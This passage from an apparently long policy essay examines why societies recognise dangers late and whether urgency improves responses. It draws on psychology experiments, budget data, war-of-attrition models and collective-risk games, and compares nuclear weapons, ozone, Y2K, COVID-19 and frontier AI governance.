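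Yudkowsky added what he called the law of continued failure: an institution that handles a problem badly will probably also mishandle the next warning about it. If it were competent enough to respond well, it wouldn't have made such basic mistakes.

Grace (2021), who studies forecasts about AI, thinks real fire alarms don't work the way the comparison assumes. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, an alarm was ringing, and the participant surrounded by actors still did not leave. She thinks people leave buildings for several reasons, including authority, habit and the unpleasant noise. More importantly, she argues that concern about most dangers grows without any single alarm, as when one person mentions a smell, another goes to look, and someone braver calls it smoke. She gives ozone and gene splicing as examples.

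Readers of Yudkowsky's essay raised other objections. One pointed out that people respond to alarms because schools drill them to, so training might work where a clear signal would not. Another thought the survey's gap was weaker evidence of confusion than it seemed, because the researchers asked about jobs had first answered questions about particular occupations and may have wanted to keep their answers consistent.

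Yudkowsky has been largely right about milestones. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists tests once proposed as signs that AGI was near, such as winning at Go and passing a Turing test, in which a machine has to seem human in conversation. AI systems have passed these tests without causing general alarm. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was also open to argument.

But the gradual process Grace describes fits the companies better. Several of their leaders endorsed a slowdown within days of Dario Amodei's September essay, which is roughly what you would expect if some had been waiting for someone else to go first. The law of continued failure is also too strong, since South Korea handled MERS badly in 2015 but then changed its laws and was among the fastest countries to test for COVID-19.

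### Misjudging exponential growth

People also tend to underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people figures for pollution that was growing exponentially and asked them to predict its level in 1979. Ninety per cent gave an answer less than half the correct figure.

The answers followed a simple pattern, which Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describe. If the true series grows as *e*^(*bx*), people continue it as

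**α × *e*^(β*bx*)**

where α is about 1 and β is typically below 0.2. In other words, they use less than a fifth of the true exponent.

The series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 grows by a factor of about 2.7 at each step and reaches about 22,000 five steps later. Someone who extrapolates from 148 using a fifth of the true exponent would predict only about 400. At METR's rate, AI time horizons grow tenfold in a year, but someone making the same mistake would predict growth of about 60 per cent.

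Timmers and Wagenaar found that giving people more data points didn't improve their forecasts of exponential growth, so watching a danger for longer may not help. Changing how the numbers appear does help. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, they found a much smaller error when they presented the series as decreasing.

In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, researchers asked people to estimate the number of cases on each of the previous five days. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports that the average estimates rose almost in a straight line, too high at first and too low at the end. Participants understated the growth by about 46 per cent, even though they were recalling the past rather than predicting the future. Correcting the mistake made people more willing to support social distancing.

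*Intuition and exponential growth* tested whether wording matters. One group learned that cases were growing by 26 per cent a day, and another that they were doubling every three days, which is almost the same rate. The correct answer to the question about future cases was about one million.

| | Share who underestimated | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Growth of 26% a day** | 90% | 15,000 |
| **Doubling every three days** | 67% | 256,000 |

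People did even worse when asked how many cases a slower spread would prevent. Given daily growth rates, they gave a median answer of 8,600, when the true figure was about 986,000. People who make this mistake will underrate early action even if they accept that the disease is dangerous. Logarithmic charts, on which each doubling takes up the same height, help. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, predictions from such charts came close to the correct values.

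These were quick guesses, and an epidemiologist can calculate the growth instead. The bias matters mainly for the ministers, managers and voters whom the epidemiologist has to convince. It also can't explain why people were slow to fix two-digit years in computer systems, where the difficulty was a distant deadline rather than rapid growth.

### Too many problems at once

Even a clear warning has to compete with other business for a government's attention. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that governments, like people, can think hard about only a few things at a time. Agencies handle thousands of routine matters at once, but a new law or a big change in spending usually needs the attention of a president, a cabinet or party leaders, who have to take up problems more or less one by one.

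Jones and Baumgartner tested this idea with budgets. If a government adjusted its spending on each problem in proportion to the news about it, and the news came from many independent sources, yearly changes in spending would roughly follow a bell curve, as sums of many independent influences tend to do. The researchers examined inflation-adjusted changes in about 60 categories of American federal spending since 1947 and found far more tiny and enormous changes than a bell curve predicts, and fewer moderate ones. On a bell curve, a change at least four standard deviations from the average would occur about once in 16,000 cases, but real budgets contain several in a few thousand.

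They argue that officials ignore weak signals while busy with something else. The gap between the policy and the problem then grows until an event or a campaign pushes the problem onto the agenda, and the government makes up for years of neglect at once. This pattern was stronger in budgets than in news coverage or congressional hearings, which suggests that rules and vetoes hold policy back even after people start paying attention.

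Sudden jumps in spending don't prove that the response came late, because wars and recessions also cause them. But the theory fits the Year 2000 bug very well. For 25 years hardly anyone disputed the arithmetic, but managers always had something more urgent to do. The theory may also fit early 2020. Britain confirmed its first COVID-19 cases on 31 January, the day it left the European Union, while the US Senate was holding President Trump's first impeachment trial. Nobody can say whether ministers would have acted sooner in a quieter month.

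### Experts, officials and the public

Recognition depends on officials, or on managers where a company controls the technology. Experts and the public matter because they can persuade or pressure those people, and can sometimes act themselves.

| | Who saw the need early | Who held up recognition |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | Some physicists | Nobody for long; governments disagreed about terms |
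| **Gene splicing** | A few biologists | Other biologists, until 1973–74 |
| **Ozone layer** | Atmospheric chemists and many American shoppers | European governments, and the American one in the early 1980s |
| **Year 2000 bug** | Some programmers | Managers, then heads of government |
| **COVID-19** | Many scientists, and officials in Taiwan | Western ministers and their advisers |
| **Energy** | Climate scientists | Politicians, until 1988 |
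| **Frontier AI** | Some researchers and company heads | The US government, with experts still divided |

The public was rarely the last to notice a danger. Americans stopped buying CFC sprays before they were banned, and people in England began keeping apart before the Covid lockdown. In 1924 newspapers covered the deaths from leaded petrol in lurid detail, and the reassurance came from a committee of experts. Public opinion becomes a bigger obstacle once the danger is recognised and voters have to pay for the remedy, as the French government found when it tried to raise fuel taxes.

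The experts usually had to persuade people who knew less and had more to lose, except in gene splicing, where the experts were also in charge. Persuasion is much harder when the experts disagree. AI researchers still differ widely about how dangerous their work is, so a politician who prefers not to act can find a distinguished scientist who agrees, as European governments could with CFCs before the joint assessment of 1986.

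## Whether urgency makes societies more capable

Recognizing a problem late would matter less if fear made people better at solving it, because a government that had wasted five years could catch up. The crisis hypothesis suggests this can happen, but threat rigidity theory suggests alarm may make things worse.

The crisis hypothesis is that a crisis makes a government more likely to adopt a reform that people already knew they needed but that somebody had been blocking. This is more specific than the obvious claim that governments do more about large problems than small ones. Whether the hypothesis holds should depend on what was blocking the reform.

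### Waiting for the other side to pay

*Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1989; journal version 1991) gives the best-known explanation of why countries put up with huge deficits and high inflation for years after everyone has agreed that the situation can't last. Alesina and Drazen argue that the groups involved disagree about who should pay to end it. In France, Germany and Italy after the First World War, parties of the right wanted taxes on goods and flat taxes on income, while parties of the left wanted levies on wealth. Each side held out in the hope that the other would give in. The French programme that finally worked, in 1926, was much like one that had failed in 1924. By 1926 the right had consolidated its power, and the working class bore most of the cost.

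Economists call this a war of attrition, a model they borrowed from biologists studying animals that fight over a prize until one gives up. The simplest version appears in Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*. Two equally strong sides each lose *c* for every period the fight lasts, and whoever outlasts the other wins a prize worth *v*. If holding out were clearly worthwhile, nobody would ever give in, and if it clearly weren't, both would give in at once. So in a balanced fight each side must be indifferent. One more period costs *c*, and it wins *v* if the other side gives in during that period, which happens at some rate λ. Indifference requires *c* = λ*v*, so λ = *c*/*v*. Either side's surrender ends the fight, so it ends at twice that rate, and

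**expected delay = *v*/(2*c*)**

A budget dispute can illustrate the crisis hypothesis. Suppose the losing side will pay $12 billion more than the winner, and each month of deadlock costs each side $1 billion. The expected delay is six months. If a crisis doubles the monthly cost, the expected delay falls to three months.

The crisis doesn't save the two sides any money, though, since each expects to lose $6 billion whether over six months or three. *The Benefits of Crises for Economic Reforms* (Drazen and Grilli, 1990) presents a model in which a crisis leaves society better off overall, because the gain from ending the conflict sooner can outweigh the harm the crisis does. In the simple version the two effects cancel exactly, so a net gain would need something extra, such as bystanders who suffer for as long as the deadlock lasts.

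If the prize doubles along with the cost, the expected delay is six months again, because it depends only on the ratio of prize to cost. This may well happen in a technology race, since a more powerful weapon or AI model can make racing more dangerous and winning more valuable. Growing danger would then be no reason to expect an earlier agreement.

Reducing what each side can gain by holding out also shortens a deadlock. In Alesina and Drazen's model, reform is immediate if each side will pay half the cost whatever happens, because neither gains by waiting. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund similarly settled who would pay for developing countries to switch chemicals. Anything that makes a deadlock easier to live with prolongs it. Alesina and Drazen give the example of indexation, which eases the effects of inflation by automatically raising wages and other payments with prices. With climate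 change, much of the cost of waiting falls on people who aren't yet born or have no vote, so the cost to the negotiating governments, *c*, is small.

The formula is only a rough guide, because the same game has other solutions. Levin points out that one side may give in at once because it expects the other never to. Oddly, in the balanced solution, if one side values the prize at 10 and the other at 5, the side that wants it less wins two times in three. It is more realistic to make the sides uncertain about each other's strength, but *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) shows that this version has infinitely many solutions. The usual ways of choosing among them work only if there is an upper limit on how much a side could value winning. So the model explains why a crisis might help but can't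 predict how long a particular deadlock will last.

### What governments did after economic crises

Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, tested the idea on a large sample of rich and developing countries between 1960 and 2003. They counted a year as a crisis if the government deficit or inflation was in the worst quarter of their data, which meant a deficit above 4.75 per cent of national income or inflation above about 14 per cent. They measured how much further the deficit or inflation fell after crisis years than after other years, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide fluctuations.

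| Extra fall after a crisis year, in percentage points | After one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| **Deficit, countries without a directly elected president** | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| **Deficit, countries with one** | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| **Inflation, countries without a directly elected president** | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| **Inflation, countries with one** | 11.6 | 24.7 |

After crises, deficits also fell further where the leader faced fewer legal constraints. In the first year, they fell further where one party controlled both the government and the legislature. This fits the war of attrition explanation, because a strong government can impose a settlement without waiting for its opponents to give in. Alesina and colleagues add that such governments aren't better in general, since they may also put most of the burden on people too weak to resist.

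The main difficulty is that better years tend to follow bad ones anyway. A country that runs a deficit of 7 per cent because it had to rescue a bank will usually run a smaller one the next year without reforming anything. The researchers found a stronger effect when they set the threshold for a crisis higher, but ordinary recovery from extreme years would produce that too. They also acknowledge that cause and effect are hard to separate, because a country without a crisis has nothing to stabilise. The difference between types of government is better evidence for their theory, since it's less obvious why the effects of bad luck would fade faster under a president.

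Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *Policies in Hard Times* (2021), which examined 70 countries from 1973 to 2006. They studied structural economic reforms such as freer trade, competition in electricity and telecommunications, and better bank supervision, comparing the five years from the start of each banking, debt or inflation crisis with other periods. Crises had no significant effect on these reforms in democracies, while autocracies reversed reforms, perhaps because frightened rulers wanted to please powerful business interests.

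The two studies measure different things, which may explain the disagreement. Alesina and colleagues examined whether the symptoms of a crisis eased, while Gokmen and colleagues examined whether governments changed the underlying rules in a particular direction, mostly towards freer markets. A government that sensibly tightened controls after a banking collapse could count as moving backwards on that second measure. Still, if crises generally removed political obstacles, some sign of it should have appeared in the democracies.

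### When alarm narrows attention

Psychologists have a reason to expect frightened organisations to perform worse. *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981) proposed that individuals, groups and organisations under threat all take in less information, from fewer sources, and that control passes to fewer people nearer the top. Both changes push them towards whatever response they have practised most. The paper based this on a review of earlier research, including experiments on stress, not new data.

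Later studies support parts of the theory. Amabile and Conti (1999) found that creativity at a large technology company fell during a round of job cuts and recovered somewhat afterwards. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* found that threats affected organisations' actions much as earlier theories predicted, but opportunities did not. In *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*, Asija and Ringov used an outside event that affected some companies more than others, and found that companies afraid of losing knowledge could become less flexible in their research. *Old Habits Die Hard*, a literature review by DeBode and colleagues (2025), concludes that researchers still need to work out which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions. Most of this evidence is about companies, and a government facing an epidemic may behave differently.

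The American failure to test for COVID-19 looks like a good example of threat rigidity, because the CDC relied on its own kit and the emergency rules concentrated control in two agencies. The Manhattan Project is a counterexample, since its leaders were at least as frightened but pursued several methods at once.

Threat rigidity and the crisis hypothesis are more compatible than they appear, because both involve power moving towards the top. Centralisation speeds up decisions by removing people who could block them, but it also removes people who could have spotted a mistake. Staw and colleagues accepted that rigidity can help as well as harm. Falling back on a practised response is right if it suits the new danger. Taiwan's officials had practised on SARS, and in 2020 their routine was to check passengers from affected cities. Alarm should therefore help most where people have already rehearsed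 a suitable response.

### Voters reward rescue more than preparation

Rehearsals cost money, and voters give politicians little credit for paying for them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief after a disaster. Healy and Malhotra detected no such gain from spending on preparation, yet they estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of later damage. The government was spending roughly $3 billion a year on relief and about $200 million on preparation.

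The $15 figure comes from storms and floods in one country, and it depends on how well a statistical model can predict damage that didn't happen. Voters might also reward preparation if they knew about it, since a cheque after a flood is much easier to notice than a stronger drainage system. But politicians face the same incentive whether voters are short-sighted or just uninformed. Urgency therefore brings money for the present emergency, but once the fear passes, politicians have little electoral reason to keep funding preparation for the next one. This probably helps explain why American pandemic programmes shrank within a few years of a disease that killed more than a million Americans.

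### Games in which everyone can lose

Experiments can separate the effect of danger from everything else that happens in a real crisis. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, a fair share of €20 each, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, all six risked losing their remaining money, with a probability the researchers had announced at the start.

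| Chance of losing everything if the group fell short | Groups that reached the target | What a player kept by paying a fair share in a successful group | What a player could expect if nobody paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| **50%** | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| **10%** | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

Groups cooperated more when the danger was greater, which fits the crisis hypothesis. With a 10 per cent risk, it made financial sense for a group to miss the target. But with a 90 per cent risk, every player would have been five times better off if the group succeeded, and half the groups still failed, most of them narrowly. Players knew what was at stake but tried to leave the last few euros to someone else. With only ten groups per version, a gap at least as large as five successes to one would appear about 7 per cent of the time even if the risk made no difference. The amounts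 that players paid in did follow the same pattern, however.

Scott Barrett, the economist who studied the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, ran a related experiment with Astrid Dannenberg. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they put students in groups of ten, with ten groups for each version of the game. Players contributed chips that cost them up to €1 each, and if the group fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. They could discuss a target and make pledges first, but the pledges were not binding.

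When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, about eight in ten groups reached it. Groups did roughly as well when they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed and hardly any group escaped the loss.

The arithmetic explains why. With a known threshold, a player in a group heading for exactly 150 chips who keeps back one chip saves €1 and loses €15. With the uncertain threshold, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player. Each chip in the fund also pays every player 5 cents regardless. The player therefore spends €1 to gain 20 cents, although the ten players together gain €2. By the same calculation, selfish players should cooperate only when the possible thresholds span fewer than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Sensitivity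 of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, tested ranges of different widths and found such a dividing line, with groups often succeeding when the range was narrow and almost always failing when it was wide.

This is discouraging because most of the dangers in the seven cases had no known threshold. The Year 2000 bug had an exact date, but nobody can say how much warming would melt a particular ice sheet, or how capable an AI system must be before people can't control it. Better science may help less than one would hope, since narrowing the range of possible thresholds does little good until the range is quite narrow.

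Games played by students for the price of a meal are limited evidence about how states behave. The players had equal wealth and would all suffer equally, and none of them could profit from another's loss. States differ on all these points, which should make cooperation harder. But governments also meet repeatedly, can write treaties that punish outsiders, and have years to build trust, which should make it easier. The Montreal Protocol succeeded even though nobody could name a safe level of CFC production with confidence. The experiments show most clearly that fear alone doesn't remove the temptation to leave the work to others, since all the players understood the danger.

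### Preparing before the alarm

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study from the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) examine what kind of crisis it would take to produce lasting rules for AI. They think binding international rules may become possible only after a serious AI crisis. They don't wish for one, but they argue that governments should prepare so that a crisis, if it comes, leads to good rules instead of hasty ones.

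To find out what determines whether urgency makes societies more capable, researchers compared three past crises, chosen because the scale of the harm and the style of response varied.

| | Financial crisis, 2007–08 | WannaCry, 2017 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | Banks failed and credit froze in many countries | Malicious software locked over 200,000 computers in a day | A pandemic killed at least seven million people |
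| **Who led the response** | Central banks and finance ministries | Security companies and a new British cyber agency | National governments, mostly separately |
| **What followed** | Stricter bank rules and a stronger international board | British reforms, few international ones | A treaty that isn't yet in force |

WannaCry encrypted people's files and demanded payment in bitcoin. It cost Britain's health service £92 million. It stopped spreading when an independent researcher bought an internet address that turned out to disable it. Because the problem was narrow and technical, experts could deal with it among themselves. But no international body had the authority to act, so little changed outside individual countries.

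Chatham House draws from these cases four factors that decide whether a crisis leads to effective rules. People must see the event as a shared danger rather than one company's or country's mistake. Someone must have the authority to act quickly, and others must accept that authority. Institutions or procedures for putting decisions into effect must already exist, because crises rarely create them from nothing. Enough of the important players must have an interest in keeping the reform once the panic is over. The financial crisis met these conditions unusually well. In the pandemic, governments quarrelled over the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines, and the WHO could not compel anyone.

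The comparison is sensible but provides weaker evidence than a test would. Three cases can't establish the importance of four factors, especially when the factors were derived from those same cases. The financial crisis also fits less well than the study suggests. The study describes it as harming all major economies symmetrically, but China's economy kept growing fast throughout. Mostly rich countries wrote the new banking rules, so even the study's best example left many affected countries with little say. COVID-19 counts as a failure here because the study is about international rules, though the same emergency led to the fastest vaccine development in history.

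Their practical advice depends less on the theory. Chatham House recommends that governments draft agreements now, in separate parts that they can combine to suit whatever happens. One precedent is the Kigali Amendment on HFCs. American-led negotiators had a full draft years before governments were ready to agree in 2016. The think tank also suggests private channels between rival governments, teams of experts who can cross borders, and ways to shut down an AI system quickly. As with Friedman's rule, emergency powers would take effect automatically when agreed conditions were met, with courts and public reporting to prevent abuse.

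*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, describes simulated crises in which international negotiations were too slow to be useful and governments knew only what the AI developer chose to tell them. The simulations can't show that an agreement prepared in advance would have worked, but they do suggest that time is lost in negotiating.

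A draft won't help if the obstacle is a conflict of interest. The Acheson-Lilienthal report was ready within a year of Hiroshima, and international control of atomic energy still failed. Countries also took years to agree on the Kigali draft. Preparation shortens the time people spend writing rules, but not the war of attrition over who gives way. A plan for the wrong crisis might even do harm if frightened officials cling to it.

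### Speed, quality and staying power

The seven cases are a rough test of whether urgency improves everything about a response or only its speed. Some cases have two rows because people reacted differently to different parts of the problem.

| | Speed once people felt the urgency | Quality | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Building the atom bomb** | About three years from approval of the plants | It worked, at enormous cost | The weapons are still here |
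| **Controlling it after Cuba** | Hotline in 8 months, partial test ban in 10 | Arsenals kept growing | The last limits on American and Russian arsenals expired in 2026 |
| **Gene splicing** | Pause about 13 months after the scientists' vote | Stricter than most work needed, then relaxed | Rules lasted nearly 50 years, mainly for publicly funded work |
| **Ozone layer** | Treaty 28 months after the ozone-hole paper | Too weak at first, but easy to tighten | Still in force |
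| **Year 2000 bug** | Three or four years | Systems kept working, with some waste | Some cheap repairs will expire |
| **COVID-19 vaccines** | 326 days from genome to authorisation | Very good | The United States has cut its support for mRNA vaccines |
| **COVID-19 tests in the US** | Months to reach adequate numbers | Poor at first | Preparedness funding has shrunk |
| **Oil and gas shocks** | France decided in 5 months; Germany opened a terminal in 10 | Effective but expensive | The equipment will last for decades |
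| **Climate change** | Binding targets took about five years from the 1992 convention | Too weak | Repeatedly weakened or abandoned |
| **Frontier AI in 2026** | Companies paused in weeks; no federal law after four months | Hard to check from outside | Too early to judge |

Urgency usually made societies act faster, but how well they acted depended heavily on what they had ready. Vaccine makers had earlier research to build on, France had a reactor design, and programmers knew how to fix dates. Where people had to improvise, as with American test kits or the first German gas terminals, the results were worse or cost far more than expected. In these cases, societies mostly relied on existing capacity and couldn't quickly build what was missing.

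A crisis sometimes leaves a society better able to handle the next one. South Korea changed its testing law after MERS, and the ozone treaty set up expert panels that made each later decision easier. But these gains came from deliberate work in the calmer years after the shock, when politicians had the least incentive to act.

Whether a measure lasts seems to depend on who benefits from it once the fear has gone. A reactor or a gas terminal has owners and employees who will defend it for as long as it runs. Companies that had invested in substitutes for CFCs did not want CFCs to come back. An arms limit has few such defenders, and every new government has to decide again whether to keep it. President Biden's order on AI lasted 15 months because the next president could revoke it with a signature.

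Societies have generally been better at building things than at holding back, partly because building needs only one group to succeed, while restraint usually needs everyone. If five independent groups each have a 50 per cent chance of doing what is needed, whether building or holding back, and alarm raises that to 80 per cent, the chance that at least one builds the thing rises from 97 per cent to nearly 100. The chance that all five hold back rises from 3 per cent to 33. Urgency helps restraint more in this example, but restraint still fails about two times out of three.

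Frightened governments also spend freely. The money solves many engineering problems, but it can't simply buy a rival's consent. In a race, fear may even lead people to develop the dangerous technology themselves, as it did when Szilard's fear of a German atomic bomb led to an American one.

But restraint can be fast. Biologists stopped their own experiments in 1974, Britain ordered a lockdown within days of accepting that it had an epidemic, and OpenAI halted its most advanced training for 11 days in September 2026. In each case, a small group or a single authority could give the order. Building can also go badly when one office holds everything up, as happened with the American test kits. So the number of parties who have to agree probably matters more than whether they are building or refraining. Urgency works well on a body that can act alone, but it does much less to create agreement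 among rivals. One reason, as in the war of attrition, is that each rival may still do better by waiting.

Societies can sometimes address a dangerous technology by building a replacement, rather than relying on restraint alone. The limits on CFCs succeeded partly because they led chemical companies to develop replacements, and cheap solar panels have probably done more for the climate than most promises to burn less coal. This approach doesn't work for every danger. For example, nobody has proposed a safer substitute for a mirror bacterium that would satisfy someone determined to make one.

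### Missing cases and lucky survivors

Relying on famous cases probably makes crises look more useful than they are, because people forget the disasters that led to no reform. Suppose 100 crises occur and 20 lead to reform. If historians write about 18 of those 20 but only 12 of the other 80, a careful reader of their books will conclude that 60 per cent of crises lead to reform, when only 20 per cent do. Chatham House's introduction mentions Chernobyl and the financial crisis, both followed by new international rules, but many school shootings, famines and bank failures have changed very little.

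The cross-country studies avoid much of this problem because the researchers decided what counted as a crisis before looking at what followed. Their mixed results therefore deserve more weight than a collection of striking stories, even though budgets and trade rules are very different from nuclear weapons. Nobody seems to have assembled a comparable list of technological warnings and accidents, chosen without regard to how they ended, though it would be quite valuable, if tedious to compile.

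Luck is harder to account for, because a fortunate response can look skilful and we can learn little from a handful of good outcomes about the risk people ran. Suppose each nuclear crisis carries either a 1 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of war, and you think both equally likely. After five crises that end peacefully, your confidence in the lower figure should rise only from 50 to 62 per cent, because five peaceful endings are quite likely in either case.

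Survivorship bias makes even that modest reassurance doubtful. If a war would have left nobody to write its history, then every historian lives in a world where such crises ended peacefully, however likely war was. Most wars would leave survivors, so the bias only partly affects the record on nuclear weapons, and it hardly affects the record on a harm like leaded petrol, which left plenty of people to document it. The bias is most serious for the dangers where it is riskiest to rely on learning from a crisis.

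Near misses are better evidence of how dangerous a crisis was, because survivors can count them. The incidents of 27 October 1962 are a better guide to the danger of the Cuban missile crisis than the peaceful settlement the next day. That danger should also be weighed against the benefits of the hotline and the partial test ban, which the crisis helped bring about.
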